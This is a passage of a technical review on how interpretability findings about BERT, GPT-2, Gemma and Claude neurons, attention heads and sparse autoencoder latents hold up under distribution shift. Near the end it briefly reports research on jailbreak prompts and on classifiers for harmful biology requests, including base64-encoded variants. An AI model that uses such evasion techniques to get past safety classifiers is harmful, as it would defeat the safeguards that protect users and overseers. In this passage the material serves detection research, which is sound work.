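The study does not show that neuron 221 has three jobs, because both annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets of sentences for randomly chosen directions, which have no particular reason to do anything in the model. The researchers attribute the illusion mainly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space. Sentences from the four collections lie in separate regions, and within each region similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and share a topic, and the topic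 differs between collections because each has different sentences at its edge. The researchers also attribute the illusion to people seeing patterns too readily.

Some directions in BERT had a stable meaning across all four collections, but most patterns found in one collection did not extend to the others. The researchers sorted each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted the words in each group. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four collections, though that is still far more than would do so by chance.

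The obvious remedy is more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its findings about neurons that predict a particular next word may avoid the illusion, partly because each neuron's top examples came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. This is reassuring about the strongest activations, but the study did not examine what the same neurons do at lower activations.

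### Attention heads with several jobs

Ablation gives stronger evidence of reuse because it shows what a component contributes, not just what it responds to. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) studied attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". It identified them using eight lists of ordered words, including numbers, days, months and letters.

Moving to the next item in a list seems to rely only partly on a representation shared across different kinds of list. In Pythia-1.4B, the researchers trained a linear probe to read the last digit of numerals from the representation that feeds the head. The probe also gave the right digit for the position of 94 out of 102 other tokens, such as 2 for "February". However, editing these digit features changed the head's output for months and number words but failed for days and letters.

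The researchers then looked at what the head does in ordinary text. They drew 128 random passages from the Pile and, at every position, replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average. Where this made the prediction worse, they classified what the head had been doing. Predicting the next item accounted for 38.2% of the head's total benefit. The head also completed acronyms (attending to "Defense" could help it predict "OSD"), copied earlier words, and predicted later items that were not the next one, such as "third" after "first". Another 28.7% of the benefit fitted none of these categories.

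The eight lists contained no acronyms, so a study that used only those lists could not have found the acronym job. Both jobs can also be relevant to the same text. Gould and colleagues point out that a passage that mentions "the First Limited Corporation" might continue with either "Second" or "FLC".

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the ten SAE latents most closely tied to each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. The ten latents were all closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two tasks. The true share may be lower, because the researchers may have missed abstract properties that some apparently unrelated latents share. They checked the result for one head without an SAE. They built a synthetic dataset for each of its two apparent tasks and ablated every head in its layer, and this head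 mattered most on both datasets.

### The same part in two tasks

A component can also do the same thing in two different tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the indirect object task with one in which the model reads that there is a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and has to give the colour of the pencil. They used GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model in which Wang and colleagues found the original circuit.

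The two circuits together contain 32 attention heads, and 25 of these (78%) belong to both. The heads that detect repetition and the heads that copy a word into the prediction have the same roles in both tasks. But in the name task, inhibition heads steer the copying heads' attention away from the repeated name, whereas in the colour task, three other heads steer it towards the object in the question.

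The inhibition heads were still active in the colour task, but they did not help. They attended to all the colours, right and wrong, and overwriting their values slightly improved the answers. Merullo and colleagues then intervened on these three heads and on a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, forcing all four to attend only to the wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. When they intervened on the inhibition heads alone, accuracy reached 81.5% and the copying heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names.

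This shows that the link between the inhibition heads and the copying heads works in both tasks, although it doesn't make the model better at the new task, since the researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend. The narrower description of what the inhibition heads do, which is to steer the copying heads away from whatever the inhibition heads attend to, therefore holds on the new inputs, but the description of their purpose as removing the wrong answers does not.

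Heads can also be shared across inputs for reasons other than a shared algorithm, such as a common answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that heads selected on symbolic prompts also had an effect on prompts in ordinary language. Both sets of prompts required a yes or no answer, so the heads may help weigh the evidence or may only help produce the answer. The paper concludes that we shouldn't assume that heads will be reused in a new setting, or that they won't be. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found that some heads helped with several grammatical relations and in more than one language direction. It suggests that their outputs share some component, in which case these heads would also be doing one general job.

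### Addition in texts that are not sums

The clearest example of a component doing the same job in unexpected contexts comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced the model's MLP layers with a network of sparsely active features, similar to SAE latents. One feature was active on prompts such as "36+59=", where the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

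The same feature was active in astronomical tables, lists of costs and academic citations, and the examples suggest that it did the same job in each, adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. In one table, observation periods last 38 or 39 minutes and the current one started at minute 6, so it should end at minute 45. Another example cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the volume's year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. The researchers tested this reading by swapping the feature for the one that adds 9 and 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit of a sum.

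The label "adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9" covers all these cases, including the citations, and it correctly predicted the result of an intervention in a context with no plus sign. Someone who had labelled the feature "arithmetic problems" would have counted the citations as false alarms.

A component can do the same job on two inputs but affect the output differently. Given "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model answers 27. Its features for 4 + 5 normally promote "9" as the answer, but here they also pass 9 on as an intermediate result, and other features indicate that a multiplication is still to come. Someone who compared only the effects on the final answer might wrongly conclude that the features for 4 + 5 do two different jobs. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their examples are selected successes, and that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts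 they try.

### Latents that mix meanings

Researchers developed SAEs largely to separate the concepts that neurons mix, but their latents can also mix concepts. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes one latent that responds to both baked cookies and web cookies, and another that responds to three uses of the word "let". A modified training method assigned these meanings to separate latents.

Words with several meanings also allow a systematic test. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) collected 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space". In half the pairs the word has the same meaning (two kinds of gap), and in the other half it has different meanings (a gap and outer space). A good SAE's most active latent on the shared word should be the same in both sentences if the meaning is the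 same, and different otherwise.

Scoring both identical and different meanings matters, because an SAE with random activations would give different latents nearly every time in either case. In GPT-2 small, larger dictionaries did better, up to about 64 latents for each entry in the activation vector. SAEs with the basic ReLU design did better than the newer TopK and JumpReLU designs, even though researchers had introduced those to improve the balance of reconstruction and sparsity. Different meanings were easier to separate from about the sixth layer onwards.

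The test is limited because it uses only the most active latent. Minegishi and colleagues note that this latent may reflect something other than the word's meaning. Two meanings can also have different most active latents while a third latent fires on both. Sharing the most active latent isn't necessarily a fault, since that latent may represent the written word "space", which is the same in both sentences.

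Some latents may have no fixed meaning. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Some of these latents form pairs with nearly opposite directions. The two latents in one such pair seemed to track facts about casinos and the search for a buyer in one text, but healthcare and a press conference in another.

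To test this, the researchers pushed the model's activations along each direction while it continued a text. A language model then judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the match was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. These latents may each act as a slot for whatever the current topic is. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that each has one constant but very abstract meaning, but even then, a label based on one text will not fit the next.

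Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how far a latent's effects agree across contexts. They removed the same latent in many contexts of Gemma 2 2B and recorded how all the logits changed each time. If Δᵢ is the list of changes in context i, their basic score for n contexts is the average similarity between pairs:

C = (1 / (n(n − 1))) Σ cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ), summed over all i ≠ k

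C is 1 if removing a latent always pushes the logits in the same direction, and about 0 if the directions are unrelated. Few latents had an effect with one consistent direction. Latents that help recall stored facts, such as which country a city is in, had fairly structured effects, while those that help with operations on the prompt, such as copying a word, had effects scattered in all directions.

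Yet removing nine of the scattered latents together cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing similar sets of other latents left it at 93.6% on average. Some of the scattered latents also recurred across tasks that involve copying, translation and following rules. Hoang and colleagues suggest that the latents' effects vary because the word to be copied or translated varies. A low C therefore doesn't prove polysemantic reuse, since a latent that helps to copy "chair" in one prompt and "river" in another does the same job each time but changes different logits.

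### A procedure for detecting reuse

Someone who has described a component on its discovery data can look for further jobs as follows.

1. Choose several contexts, including those in which people will use the description, and sample from each one separately. Pooling them would let a common job crowd out a rare one.
2. Within each context, take examples from the whole range of activation (strong, medium, weak and inactive), and mix in random texts as a control. Whoever writes the descriptions should not know which are which, because even random sets often seem to have a theme.
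3. Write a description for each context, then try to find one that covers them all. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) automates part of this by allowing a feature several descriptions and scoring how much they differ.
4. Ablate the component in each context and compare the effects with those of ablating similar components. Measure the effect on what the description predicts, such as the logit of the word to be copied, as well as the overall change in the logits.
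5. Test the common description on a context that nobody used to write it.

Checking a latent's activations and effects separately is worthwhile because they can reflect different concepts. *From Input to Output* (2026) compares the texts that activate a latent with the words it promotes. Sometimes the two express the same concept. Sometimes they express different but related concepts, as with a latent that activates on text about tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. In other cases, they have no apparent link.

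| One description predicts when it is active | One description predicts its effect | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | One job, perhaps an abstract one, like adding 6 and 9 |
| No | No | Polysemantic reuse, like succession and acronyms |
| Yes | No | One job whose result later layers use in different ways, like the 9 in (4 + 5) × 3 |
| No | Yes | Several triggers for one effect, or an abstract concept that nobody has named yet |

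Ablating a polysemantic head disrupts all its jobs at once. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that a drop in performance therefore shows that the head matters, but not which function it served. This is a serious problem when two jobs occur in the same text, because sampling texts separately for each job can't isolate either one. Backup components may also hide the effect of ablation in one context but not in another. Averaging over a context can conceal several mechanisms within a single task, and a search that concentrates on activations will provide little evidence about texts on which a latent should fire but doesn't.

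Sampling more of the discovery data can't replace sampling new contexts. In the example with concepts A and B, a researcher who read 300 random firings from the discovery data would have a 5% chance of seeing no examples of B. If B were ten times rarer in that data, the chance would be 74%, and the label's precision on the shifted data would still be 17%. A sample of 300 firings from the shifted data would include about 250 on B.

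## Does the sparse autoencoder still fit the activations?

Any claim about a latent on new inputs assumes that the SAE can still describe the model's activations on those inputs. If the SAE reconstructs them badly, the model may be using directions that no latent expresses, and a researcher who ablates latents will miss part of what the model does. Checking the fit requires only activations from the new inputs, not labels or interpretations, so it makes sense to do this before testing individual latents.

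### Three measures of fit

The researcher runs the same SAE on held-out discovery data and on shifted data, and compares three numbers:

- Relative reconstruction error: the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², divided by the variance of the activations in the same dataset. Without the division, activations twice as large would have four times the error even if the SAE fitted them equally well.
- Number of active latents: how many entries of z are above zero. A rise means that the SAE needs more pieces to describe the activations. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of latents, so the count is uninformative for them.
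- Added loss: ΔCE = CE(ĥ) − CE(h). Here CE(h) is the model's prediction loss (cross-entropy) when it runs normally, and CE(ĥ) is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

Suppose the normal loss is 3.0 on discovery data and 4.0 on shifted data, and the reconstruction raises these to 3.1 and 4.3. The added loss rises from 0.1 to 0.3, which suggests a worse fit. The rise from 3.0 to 4.0 only means the new text is harder to predict.

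One of the three numbers can get worse while the others don't. A small error in a direction that later layers rely on may add a lot of loss, while a large error in an unused direction adds none. An SAE may also keep its error down by activating more latents.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, counted how many distinct sparse autoencoder latents became active over a text as they added typos. They trained a small character-level GPT-2-style model on simple stories without typos, so typos were new to the model and did not change how the text split into tokens. With a typo in every word, nearly 30% more latents became active, and the increase was almost proportional to the share of misspelt words.

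The researchers found a similar increase in Llama 3.1 8B and call the extra latents spurious. This increase is harder to interpret, because Llama's training text must have contained plenty of typos. Some of the extra latents may therefore correctly represent misspellings or word fragments, and counting latents doesn't show which ones do.

### When the activations rotate

In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose that the fit gets worse because the shifted activations lie mainly along different directions from the ones the dictionary covers best.

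To make this precise, let M be the average of hhᵀ over a dataset. This matrix records how much energy (squared length) the activations have in each direction. Its r leading eigenvectors are the r perpendicular directions that hold the most energy, and the space they span is the active subspace. Write Π_shift for the projection onto the active subspace of the shifted data, which keeps the part of a vector inside that space and removes the rest. Let Π_dec be the projection onto the r directions along which the dictionary's columns are most concentrated (the leading left singular vectors of W_dec). The faithfulness gap is

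Δ = ‖Π_shift − Π_dec‖

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is 0 if the two subspaces coincide and √(2r) if they are at right angles.

Lim and colleagues prove two bounds. One limits how large the gap can become for a dictionary whose subspace matches the active subspace of the discovery data:

Δ ≤ (2/γ_disc) ‖M_shift − M_disc‖

Here γ_disc is the difference between the r-th and the next eigenvalue of M_disc. The other bound concerns the cost of a gap. Projecting the shifted activations onto the dictionary's subspace loses some energy, and the excess loss is the amount beyond what the best subspace of the same size would lose:

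(γ_shift/2) Δ² ≤ excess loss ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2) Δ²

λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M_shift, and γ_shift is the difference between its r-th and next eigenvalues. If γ_shift is above zero, any misalignment costs something, and a small misalignment cannot cost much.

In a two-dimensional example with r = 1, suppose the discovery activations lie along the horizontal axis and the dictionary's one direction matches it. The shifted activations have length 1 and point 30° from that axis. Projecting them onto it keeps cos 30°, or about 0.87, of their length and 75% of their energy, so 25% is lost. The gap is √(2 sin² 30°) = √0.5, or about 0.71. M_shift has eigenvalues 1 and 0, so both sides of the bound on lost energy equal ½ × 0.5 = 0.25, which matches the 25% computed directly.

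The bound on the size of the gap is much looser. M_shift and M_disc also differ by 0.71, and γ_disc is 1, so the bound is 1.41. No gap can exceed 1.41 when r = 1 anyway, so the bound gives no information here.

Lim and colleagues measured the gap in two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. They studied SAEs and transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. The shifted data was web text from after the models' training, financial filings, and prompts meant to induce false statements. The largest possible gap is 11.31 when r = 64.

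| | Discovery data | Later web text | Financial filings | Prompts inducing false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 |
| Pythia transcoder | 7.73 | 8.72 | 10.75 | 10.46 |
| GPT-2 SAE | 9.76 | 9.75 | 10.98 | 10.95 |
| Pythia SAE | 9.95 | 10.20 | 11.10 | 11.03 |

The transcoders behave roughly as the geometric account predicts, with a moderate gap on the discovery data and a large one on filings. The SAEs' gap was already close to the maximum on the discovery data. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space would have a gap of about 10.8, so the SAE's main subspace was no better aligned than a random one on filings and only a little better on the discovery data. But an SAE with 24,576 directions can in principle express any vector in that space, so the 64 directions along which its columns are most concentrated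 are a poor guide to what it can reconstruct.

### Repairing the dictionary

The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer, the repair that Lim and colleagues propose, changes the dictionary without training it again:

1. Rotate the dictionary. Estimate the active subspace from unlabelled shifted activations, and turn the dictionary's main subspace onto it. Many rotations would do this, and the method picks the one that changes the dictionary least.
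2. Refit the decoder. Keep the latents' activation values, and solve for the decoder directions that best reconstruct the shifted activations. Penalties discourage directions that leave the active subspace or move far from the rotated dictionary.
3. Leave the encoder alone. The same latents are active, with the same values, on every input.

In the two-dimensional case, the encoder still measures the activation along the horizontal axis and gives the latent a value of 0.87. After the rotation, the reconstruction points in the right direction but is too short, which leaves an error of (1 − 0.87)², or about 2% of the energy. Refitting makes the decoder vector 1.15 times as long, which removes this error.

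On the prompts meant to induce false statements, the repair cut the added loss from 0.0406 to 0.0017 for the GPT-2 SAE, from 0.0252 to 0.0163 for the Pythia SAE, and from 0.0652 to 0.0602 for a public SAE on Llama-3.1-8B. Lim and colleagues also measured how far the predicted token's logit fell when they removed the 32 most important latents, relative to removing all latents. The repair raised this comprehensiveness score from 1.13 to 1.30 for the GPT-2 SAE. In nearly all comparisons on the two smaller models, the repair did better than retraining on 100 million tokens of shifted text. It took under three seconds, while retraining took between 39 minutes and four hours. These times exclude the search for good settings, which the researchers chose separately for each shift by checking added loss and comprehensiveness on other examples from the same source.

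These results support the repair more strongly than the diagnosis. The unrepaired Pythia SAE had an added loss of 0.0246 on held-out discovery data and between 0.0170 and 0.0252 on the three shifts. By this measure, it fitted the shifted data about as well as the discovery data, even though its gap was close to the maximum. The repair also raised the SAE's comprehensiveness score on held-out discovery data from 1.44 to 1.51, so an improvement on shifted data doesn't show that the shift caused a problem.

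Closing the gap does not always help. For the GPT-2 transcoder on the prompts inducing false statements, rotation alone reduced the gap to zero, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting alone raised comprehensiveness to 0.85, and doing both raised it to 0.96. For SAEs, by contrast, the settings the researchers selected used rotation without refitting in four of the six combinations of model and shift.

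A repaired dictionary's labels also need to be checked again. Lim and colleagues point out that a latent with the same activation values may not keep its meaning or effects, because these also depend on the decoder's directions. On a prompt where the next word should be "American", they took three transcoder latents and added up how strongly their directions favoured nationality words over unrelated words. The total was −0.55 before the repair and +1.39 after it, with identical activation values. The same latents would therefore seem to work against the answer in the original dictionary and in favour of it in the repaired one.

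Such reversals were uncommon in a broader test. Lim and colleagues used discovery data to choose latents for nationalities, first names and professions, then compared their direct effects before and after the repair. The sign stayed the same in 93% to 96% of cases. This is reassuring about those three concepts, but the repair does not show which latents had their effects reversed.

### When familiar concepts combine in new ways

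New combinations of concepts can also make the activations hard to describe, even if each concept keeps its old direction. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies this case.

An SAE's encoder calculates all the latents at once, with one matrix multiplication and a threshold. When the directions for two concepts overlap, as in the toy network with five features, an input containing only concept 1 also produces a reading for concept 2. The encoder can learn to subtract this false reading, but with more latents than dimensions it cannot cancel every overlap. Training favours cancelling the overlaps that matter for the combinations of concepts in the discovery data.

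Per-input inference avoids the shortcut by solving a separate problem for each activation: find the z that minimises

½‖h − W_dec z‖² + λ‖z‖₁

An algorithm called FISTA does this. It starts with every latent at zero. At each of a hundred or more steps, it compares the reconstruction with h, raises the latents whose directions match what is missing, and shrinks all the values slightly so that small ones return to zero. If only concept 1 is present, almost nothing is left for latent 2 to reconstruct once latent 1 accounts for the activation. The result depends only on the dictionary, λ and the input, so the algorithm stores no information about which concepts usually occur together.

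The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's output and the per-input solution. Amortising here means doing the work once, in training, instead of afresh for each input. To test whether this gap explains failures on new combinations of concepts, Barin-Pacela and colleagues made artificial activations from known concepts. Concept 1 appeared only with concepts from the first half of a list in the training data, and only with those from the second half in the test data. A classifier then predicted from the recovered latents whether concept 1 was stronger than 0.5.

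Per-input inference with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000, so the activations still contained the information. But SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the raw activations. More training data did not help much. With 100 concepts, the SAEs' latents correlated with the true concepts at no more than about 0.45, even after 100,000 training examples.

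Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that most of the directions in the SAE's dictionary were wrong, which better inference cannot correct. When they kept the dictionary and replaced only the encoder with per-input inference, the correlation with the true concepts generally stayed between 0.15 and 0.4. In one case with 5,000 concepts, a careful choice of λ raised it from 0.25 to 0.4, whereas the true dictionary reached about 0.95. These results from the full text conflict with the abstract in the conference proceedings, which reports that per-input inference substantially improves performance on new combinations even with an SAE's dictionary.

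An older method, which alternates between running inference on each input and updating the dictionary, learned good directions when there were few concepts. With up to 500 concepts, it reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With thousands of concepts it also failed, but about equally on old and new combinations.

A simpler experiment shows why good results on the discovery data give little assurance about new data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used three concepts, with at most two present at a time, and withheld one pair from training. Adding a layer to the encoder let it recover the concepts almost perfectly on the pairs it had been trained on, but it got the withheld pair completely wrong because it assigned every example of that pair to one of the trained pairs.

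All of this evidence comes from artificial data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried the older method on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. Classifiers trained on its latents did slightly better than those trained on SAE latents, but these tests involved no distribution shift. They note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in ordinary text.

### Finding out what went wrong

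The geometric account applies to shifts that change which directions carry the energy, such as a move from web text to financial filings, while the amortisation gap applies to new combinations of familiar concepts. The two can overlap because M depends partly on which concepts occur together, so a new combination may also rotate the active subspace slightly.

Different failures of fit need different repairs. The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer leaves the encoder's output unchanged, so it cannot correct a latent that is active when its concept is absent. Per-input inference cannot add a direction that the dictionary lacks. A researcher whose SAE fits the shifted data badly can therefore try several repairs on one part of that data and measure the fit on the rest.

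| What restores the fit | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Refitting the decoder, with the encoder unchanged | The latents carry the needed information, but their directions are out of date |
| Per-input inference with the old dictionary, using no more latents than before | The encoder chooses the wrong latents or the wrong values |
| Only a newly trained dictionary | The old dictionary lacks directions that the shifted data needs |

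The same changes also need to be tested on held-out discovery data. Per-input inference may improve the fit there too, just as the repair by Lim and colleagues improved their scores, so only the extra improvement on shifted data suggests that the shift harmed the fit. If the fit was already poor on the discovery data, the SAE was a bad description from the start, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues found in most of their artificial cases.

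### Poor fit as a warning

If unusual inputs fit badly, then a bad fit could serve as a warning that an input is unusual. Suresh and colleagues combine two signs of misfit in one score:

F = ‖h − ĥ‖²/s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is how often latent i was active there. A latent active half the time adds nothing to the score, while one active once in a thousand times adds 6.9 per unit of activation.

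In the small model trained on stories, the average score was 527.9 for clean text and 568.7 when half the words had typos. When a fifth of the words had typos, the scores overlapped considerably with those for clean text. The score is therefore more useful for comparing whole datasets than for flagging a single lightly altered text. Yet typos in just 5% of the words in exam questions lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, so light changes can still matter.

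Suresh and colleagues also examined nearly 10,000 jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to answer harmful requests. Of the 100 latents most correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active on successful prompts and 5.3 on unsuccessful ones. Choosing the latents this way makes some difference inevitable, so the stronger evidence is that successful prompts also activated more latents overall. Because all the prompts were jailbreak attempts, the comparison doesn't show how well the number of active latents would separate attacks from ordinary requests.

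Detection results are fuller for images. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on several layers of image classifiers. They scored each new image by how much its active latents differed from the average pattern for the class that the classifier predicted. The score ignores reconstruction error, so the method can flag an image even when the SAE fits it well.

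On a vision transformer, the method's average AUROC over eight sets of unfamiliar images was 0.924, against 0.894 for the best of seven existing methods. On an older type of network, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.896 and 0.893. Results also varied widely between image sets. With a threshold that allows false alarms on 5% of normal images, the transformer version misses 3.5% of handwritten digits but 84% of images in a set whose categories resemble the familiar ones. The best layer for detection also varied. Unfamiliar textures and corrupted images stood out more in earlier layers, so a check on the final layer alone could miss them.

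An alarm of this kind is evidence that an input is unusual, but the explanation may still hold on that input. Before using the alarm to detect failed explanations, a researcher should check on labelled shifted data whether the explanation fails more often on flagged inputs than on others.

### A good fit with the wrong latents

An SAE can also pass every test of fit while the wrong latents are active. Suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for complaints, (0, 1) for medical text and (0.71, 0.71) for legal text. The discovery data contains complaints and medical text but no medical complaints. A medical complaint in the shifted data has the activation (1, 1). The SAE can reconstruct this as one unit of "complaint" plus one of "medical text", or as 1.41 units of "legal text", which fits equally well but mislabels the text.

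Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second uses fewer latents and has a smaller sparsity penalty (1.41 instead of 2). An SAE that minimises its training loss would therefore activate the legal-text latent. The number of active latents would be as low as possible, and the reconstruction error and added loss would both be zero because the reconstruction equals the activation. Per-input inference would give the same wrong answer. Exact coincidences like this are unlikely in real activations, which have many more dimensions, but a near coincidence would add only a little error.

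The measures of fit, like the training loss, are averages, so they can look excellent even when the direction of a rarely active latent is badly out of date. Measuring the error separately on tokens where the latent is active would help reveal this. Finding tokens where the latent should have been active but wasn't requires labelled examples of the concept.

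## Does a latent still detect its concept?

To test a latent that seems to detect complaints, a researcher needs labelled complaints and other texts from both the discovery data and the shifted data. The test then has five steps:

1. Choose the latent on the discovery data. Score every latent by how well it separates the labelled examples, take the best, and read some of the texts that activate it.
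2. Freeze the detector. If z is the latent's activation value, fit a and b in the score s = az + b, set a threshold, and change none of them afterwards.
3. Score the frozen detector on the shifted data. AUROC tests the readout claim, while recall and false alarms at the frozen threshold test the detection claim.
4. Train a linear probe on the same discovery examples and score it on the same shifted examples.
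5. Search all the latents again on half of the shifted data, and score the winner on the other half.

The last two steps help to explain a failure:

| Linear probe on shifted data | Best latent in the new search | Likely explanation of the old latent's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The first search picked the wrong latent |
| Works | Fails | The model carries the information, but no single latent does |
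| Fails | Works | Both the old latent and the probe learned something specific to the discovery data |
| Fails | Fails | The model may not represent the concept in a readable form here, or the labels may be wrong |

The second search tests so many latents that the best one needs to be scored on separate data. If 131,000 latents each classified 600 balanced examples at random, the best would still be right about 59% of the time. The selected latent should also be tested on the discovery data, since a latent that works only on the shifted data is no more general than the one it replaces.

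Theory gives a reason to hope that single latents will transfer. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) considers the case where the true label depends on at most k out of n features and the learned rule also uses at most k. With enough training examples, a number that grows with k log n, any such rule that fits them will very probably have a low error on new data too, as long as the features that the true label and the rule use keep roughly the same distribution. The other features can change in any way. These assumptions can fail for latents, because the concept may depend on many latents, or a latent's response to the concept may change with the topic or the language.

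### Answerable questions

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, ran most of this procedure for one concept, which was whether a question can be answered. They used Gemma 2 and SAEs with 131,000 latents. Their discovery data was 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions that the passage may or may not answer. They tested the latents on four other datasets:

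- IDK has short passages in a similar style, such as one that mentions a suspect's arrest, followed by a question about where it happened.
- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions. The unanswerable ones come from pairing a question with the passage for a similar question.
- The equations dataset gives values for two variables and then a calculation, which may include a variable with no value.
- The celebrity dataset asks for the age of an actor, who is either famous or has a randomly generated name.

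On SQuAD, the best latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8 and linear probes about 0.9. Some gap is unsurprising, because a probe can use any direction, while a latent must be picked from a fixed list.

Transfer was uneven across datasets and layers. In layer 31, several latents and the probe did well on equations. A few of the top latents matched the probe on IDK, and a few also did well on celebrities, where the probe did badly. The latents did badly on BoolQ. Results were generally worse in layer 20. The probe's transfer depended strongly on which SQuAD examples it was trained on, so it's unclear from this study which tool transfers better.

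The researchers then searched each dataset separately and found latents with an accuracy above 0.8 for each one. In layer 20, the good latents for BoolQ, equations and celebrities were different from those found by searching on SQuAD. Adding more latents to the detector improved its accuracy on SQuAD, but it did not transfer better than the best single latent. Searching on BoolQ instead of SQuAD could make transfer considerably worse, perhaps because BoolQ's unanswerable questions are all of one type.

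An accuracy of 0.8 is well above chance, so the first search did miss useful latents. But a latent can work well on one dataset without detecting answerability in general. The one that separates Gerard Butler from an invented actor may detect famous people, in which case it would be useless for equations.

Most of these results also use the latents' values before the activation function sets the low ones to zero, because many latents were inactive on these texts. The results are therefore better evidence about readout than about detection, although Heindrich and colleagues report the same overall pattern with ordinary activation values. Accuracy alone can't show whether a latent has stopped separating the classes or just needs a new threshold.

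### Other languages and images

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested how well probes on Gemma 2 9B transferred to shifted inputs in eight tasks. Three tasks involved detecting whether a text contained a certain phrase, and the shifted texts were in another language. Three concerned historical figures, and the shifted texts used altered names or cartoon characters. The other two involved judging grammar and logical entailment, and the shifted examples were harder. Probes that used a selection of sparse autoencoder latents often transferred worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations.

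One possible reason for the poor transfer was that some of the selected latents were irrelevant to the task. For three tasks that transferred poorly, the researchers took the top eight latents, asked a language model to rank their descriptions by relevance, and removed the lower-ranked ones. AUROC on the shifted data rose by 0.024 for the phrase "living room" and 0.052 for entailment, while the third task seemed to need all eight latents. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

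The most relevant latent for "living room", described as "mentions of living rooms", failed to transfer from English to French. Its AUROC was 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French one. English examples could not have revealed that the description was too broad. A second search on French text would show whether the dictionary has another latent for the French phrase.

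A latent's score can also fall because the new labels are worse, so the labels need checking too. On the grammar task, one latent's output seemed to conflict with the labels, but many of the sentences it flagged were ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote differed from a quarter of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, this latent did considerably better than logistic regression.

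Latents have also given encouraging results across languages. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful requests about biological weapons, then translated their test prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and into base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. On these prompts, a classifier that used latents had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one that used the raw activations, a larger gap than on the untranslated prompts.

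Bricken and colleagues call this work preliminary, and several details limit what it shows about a single latent. The classifier combined many latents, and the SAE's training data contained a very high share of biology text. Raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. The latents' advantage on synthetic prompts depended on using each latent's highest value in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this pooling on 60 ordinary datasets, and latents initially beat the baseline on 19.6% of them. That share fell to 8.7% once the baseline could also combine information from the whole prompt.

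The most striking transfer is from text to images. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. One was active on both mentions and images of the Golden Gate Bridge. The SAEs were trained only on text, so images are a much larger shift than a translation.

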